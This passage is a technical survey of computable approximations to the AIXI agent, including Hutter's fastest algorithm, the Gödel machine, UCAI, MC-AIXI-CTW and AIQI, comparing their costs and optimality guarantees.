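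The advantage also requires a time bound that is quick to calculate. If there is none, the algorithm can use the program's actual running time as the bound, but then the second term grows as fast as the first and $d_p$ becomes a multiplicative factor again. Hutter describes AIXI-tl as a precursor of this slower case.

Hutter's algorithm could take AIXI-tl itself as its specification, since he explains how to extend the method to programs that read and write continuously. Apart from the constants, the result would be nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably behaves the same as AIXI-tl. It would take the same actions as AIXI-tl, including the bad ones.

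Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with noticing that the algorithm can't prove its own correctness. It gives right answers only if its formal system doesn't prove falsehoods, so a proof within that system that it always matches $p^*$ would also prove the system consistent. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof, so the fastest algorithm never appears on its own list.

### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm goes through proofs in a fixed order and can't improve how it searches. Schmidhuber proposed a machine that can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs.

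The Gödel machine starts with some ordinary way of acting, such as an existing learning algorithm, and with a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, its rewards, the costs of computing and whatever its designer assumes about the environment. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

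where $u$ is typically the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. When it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite all the old code.

Schmidhuber gives an example in which the machine starts out as AIXI-tl, in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. AIXI-tl would earn nothing until it finished its setup. If the axioms describe the lever, a short proof shows that abandoning the setup to press the lever brings more reward. Hutter's bound on AIXI-tl's time per cycle leaves out the setup, but the reward lost during setup lowers $u$.

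The machine finds proofs by running Levin search over programs that write them. This can take far fewer steps than checking every string, because a short program may write a long proof. Suppose a 100-bit program writes a proof of 8,000 bits in a million steps. Levin search finds it in roughly $10^{36}$ steps, while AIXI-tl would need about $10^{2416}$ to check all strings of that length. At $10^{18}$ steps per second, Levin search would still take about 40 billion years.

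Schmidhuber proves that every switch is "globally optimal" if the axioms are consistent. The value of continuing to search already includes any better program the searcher might find later, so a program with a higher value is also better than waiting for those alternatives.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. If the searcher would need a billion years to find an excellent program, waiting for it is worth very little, so a mediocre program can pass the test today. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever switch. Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments no proof of this kind exists, and the machine then keeps its initial way of acting.

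Schmidhuber argues that a proof covering all the programs the searcher could find in future may be easier than it seems, because it only has to establish which of the two values is larger. For example, if a rewrite takes almost no time and makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, it may be easy to show, without calculating either value, that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The designer's axioms largely determine how useful the machine is. If an axiom specifies what the lever does, a short proof can show that a change is an improvement. If the axioms specify only that some computable process produces the rewards, they don't rule out the lever failing tomorrow, so proving that any change is an improvement is much harder.

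### Dropping the length limit

Katayama's Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI) keeps AIXI's action rule and sums over infinitely many environment programs, but all of them are written in a language in which every program eventually stops. Some versions of the typed lambda calculus, a simple mathematical programming language, have this property.

This makes the infinite sum manageable. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the computer has run all programs up to some length, leaving longer ones with a combined weight of at most 0.01. So far, the value of going left is 0.42 and that of going right is 0.39. The remaining programs can raise either value by at most 0.01, so left is better and the computer can stop. AIXI can't do this, because a short program that has printed nothing yet may still add its whole weight at any time.

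If the two actions have exactly the same value, the computation never ends. Katayama prevents this by changing the weight of every program by a tiny random amount, which makes the probability of an exact tie zero. He proves that a computer can then determine UCAI's action with probability 1.

According to the abstract, UCAI is "more powerful than AIXItl", partly because it has no limit on program length. But the comparison is really with the time-limited mixture that Hutter rejected. UCAI does cover more environments than that mixture, because a language of this kind can imitate any program with a timeout.

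The claim doesn't hold against the actual AIXI-tl. The ξ-value in AIXI-tl's proofs already covers all environment programs, and UCAI's list is smaller. A language in which every program stops always leaves out some computable environments that never get stuck, by the same diagonal argument that rules out any list of the computable measures. Katayama replies that an environment only has to finish one cycle at a time and can carry out longer computations over many cycles. That is a reasonable defence of his list, but it doesn't make the list longer than AIXI's. UCAI has an advantage in planning, because it always finds the best action given its own beliefs, while AIXI-tl depends on what its short policy programs can prove. Neither of Katayama's theorems compares the rewards the two agents would earn.

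UCAI is also very slow. Suppose the shortest program that fits a long history has 100 bits. The values of all actions are then of order $2^{-100}$, and the computer has to continue until the remaining weight is smaller than the difference between those values. It may have to run about $2^{100}$ programs, and it must also consider every possible course of events up to its horizon. Katayama points out that lazy evaluation, which calculates only the digits it needs, saves some of this work, and that UCAI can act on its best estimate when time runs out. But *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that UCAI has the same problem with computation time as AIXI-tl.

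### Context trees and sampled futures

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. The agent uses context trees in place of AIXI's programs. These trees predict the next bit from the most recent ones. A simple tree might look only at the last bit and predict a 1 with probability 0.9 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. Deeper trees look further back, up to a maximum depth that the designers set between 32 and 96 bits in their experiments.

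There are two context trees of depth at most 1, five of depth at most 2 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. The number roughly squares with each extra level. Even so, a method called context tree weighting calculates the exact weighted average over all of them without listing them. The trees share most of their parts, so the computer can store each shared part once and update only one node per level for each new bit. Simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI.

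To plan, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture instead of examining them all, with more samples for actions that look promising. Veness and colleagues tested it on eight small tasks and one large one. The rewards below are averages per cycle, after the agent had learned for the number of cycles shown.

| Task | Cycles of learning | Search time per cycle | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
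| Find a goal in a four-cell maze without any useful observations | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Find cheese in a maze where different places look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Listen for a tiger, then choose a door | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| The same, but stand up before opening the door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| Find the corner of a 4 × 4 grid without any useful observations | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
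| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or close to it. In the poker game, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent did at least as well as two earlier general learning algorithms on every task that allowed a comparison. But the designers chose the depth of the trees, the planning horizon and the amount of random exploration separately for each task.

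The large task was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The agent predicts well if some context tree describes its environment well. Veness and colleagues argue that its average reward approaches the best possible if the environment depends only on a limited number of recent cycles, follows fixed rules and always lets the agent recover from its mistakes. They admit that the argument "isn't completely rigorous", because their theorem covers a countable list of environments but the probabilities in the trees can vary continuously. The theorem also assumes that the agent plans to the end of its life, but the agent they tested looked between 2 and 12 cycles ahead.

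"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" suggests that images and sound would be beyond its context-tree agent. Context trees can also miss simple patterns. For example, they predict the digits of π no better than chance, although AIXI would soon learn them.

### Predicting rewards directly

More recent theoretical work has changed what the candidates predict. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, from February 2026, the agent AIQI has no list of environments and doesn't plan. Its candidates are return-predictors, which take the history and a possible action and predict the return, a weighted sum of the rewards that will follow:

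$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1})$$

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In each cycle, AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted return but sometimes acts at random.

Each return-predictor estimates the return AIQI itself will receive after an action. Unlike AIXI-tl's policy programs, these predictors need no proofs, because AIQI observes the true return $H$ cycles later and can then give more weight to the predictors that were right.

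*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI is eventually always within ε of the best value that any policy could achieve from its current position. For an ε of 0.1 and a γ of 0.9, AIQI meets this bound if it predicts 66 cycles ahead, rounds returns down to the nearest thousandth and acts at random in one cycle out of 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no agent without randomness, including AIXI, has this property when ε is below 1/4.

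The random actions make this possible, but they can also do harm. In the earlier example with two levers, AIQI pulls the red lever about once in 2,000 cycles even when it predicts with near certainty that this will cause a permanent breakdown. As with BayesExp, the guarantee still holds after the breakdown.

The proof also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the list has to include the correct predictor for the returns AIQI actually gets. These returns depend on AIQI's own choices. The paper's general solution uses a reflective oracle, so the agent with the broad guarantee is uncomputable. AIQI may also fail if another agent's actions produced the record it learns from, because it then learns how much reward that agent would get. In some such cases AIXI would learn to act optimally and AIQI would not.

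The same method of proof works for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts both its environment and its own actions. The first proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal relied on strong extra assumptions, which aren't needed if the agent does some random exploration. The new results therefore give stronger guarantees for agents with very broad lists, but searching those lists still takes a lot of computation.

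### What a cheaper search gives up

| Method | Candidates | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | all programs | $2^{\ell(p)}$ times the time that program $p$ needs | finds an answer if any program does |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | programs provably equivalent to a specification | a constant that is exponential in the proof length | nearly as fast as any of them on large inputs |
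| Gödel machine | rewrites that provably pay | exponential in the length of the program that writes the proof | every switch is better than waiting |
| UCAI | environment programs that always stop | can be exponential in program length and in the horizon | a computer can find its exact action |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | context trees of limited depth | seconds per cycle | near-optimal rewards in simple environments, by an incomplete argument |
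| AIQI | return-predictors that use an oracle | uncomputable | eventually within ε of the best value |

None of these methods combines a list of all programs with a practical search and a guarantee about rewards. The earlier example of a safe with a random password shows why this is difficult. If the password has $n$ bits and an agent can learn about it only by trying passwords, any method needs about $2^{n-1}$ attempts on average. A method can be faster only if it uses information about the password, and then only on safes that fit that information. MC-AIXI-CTW assumes that recent bits are enough to predict the next one, which made it fast enough to play Pacman but prevents it from learning the digits of π.
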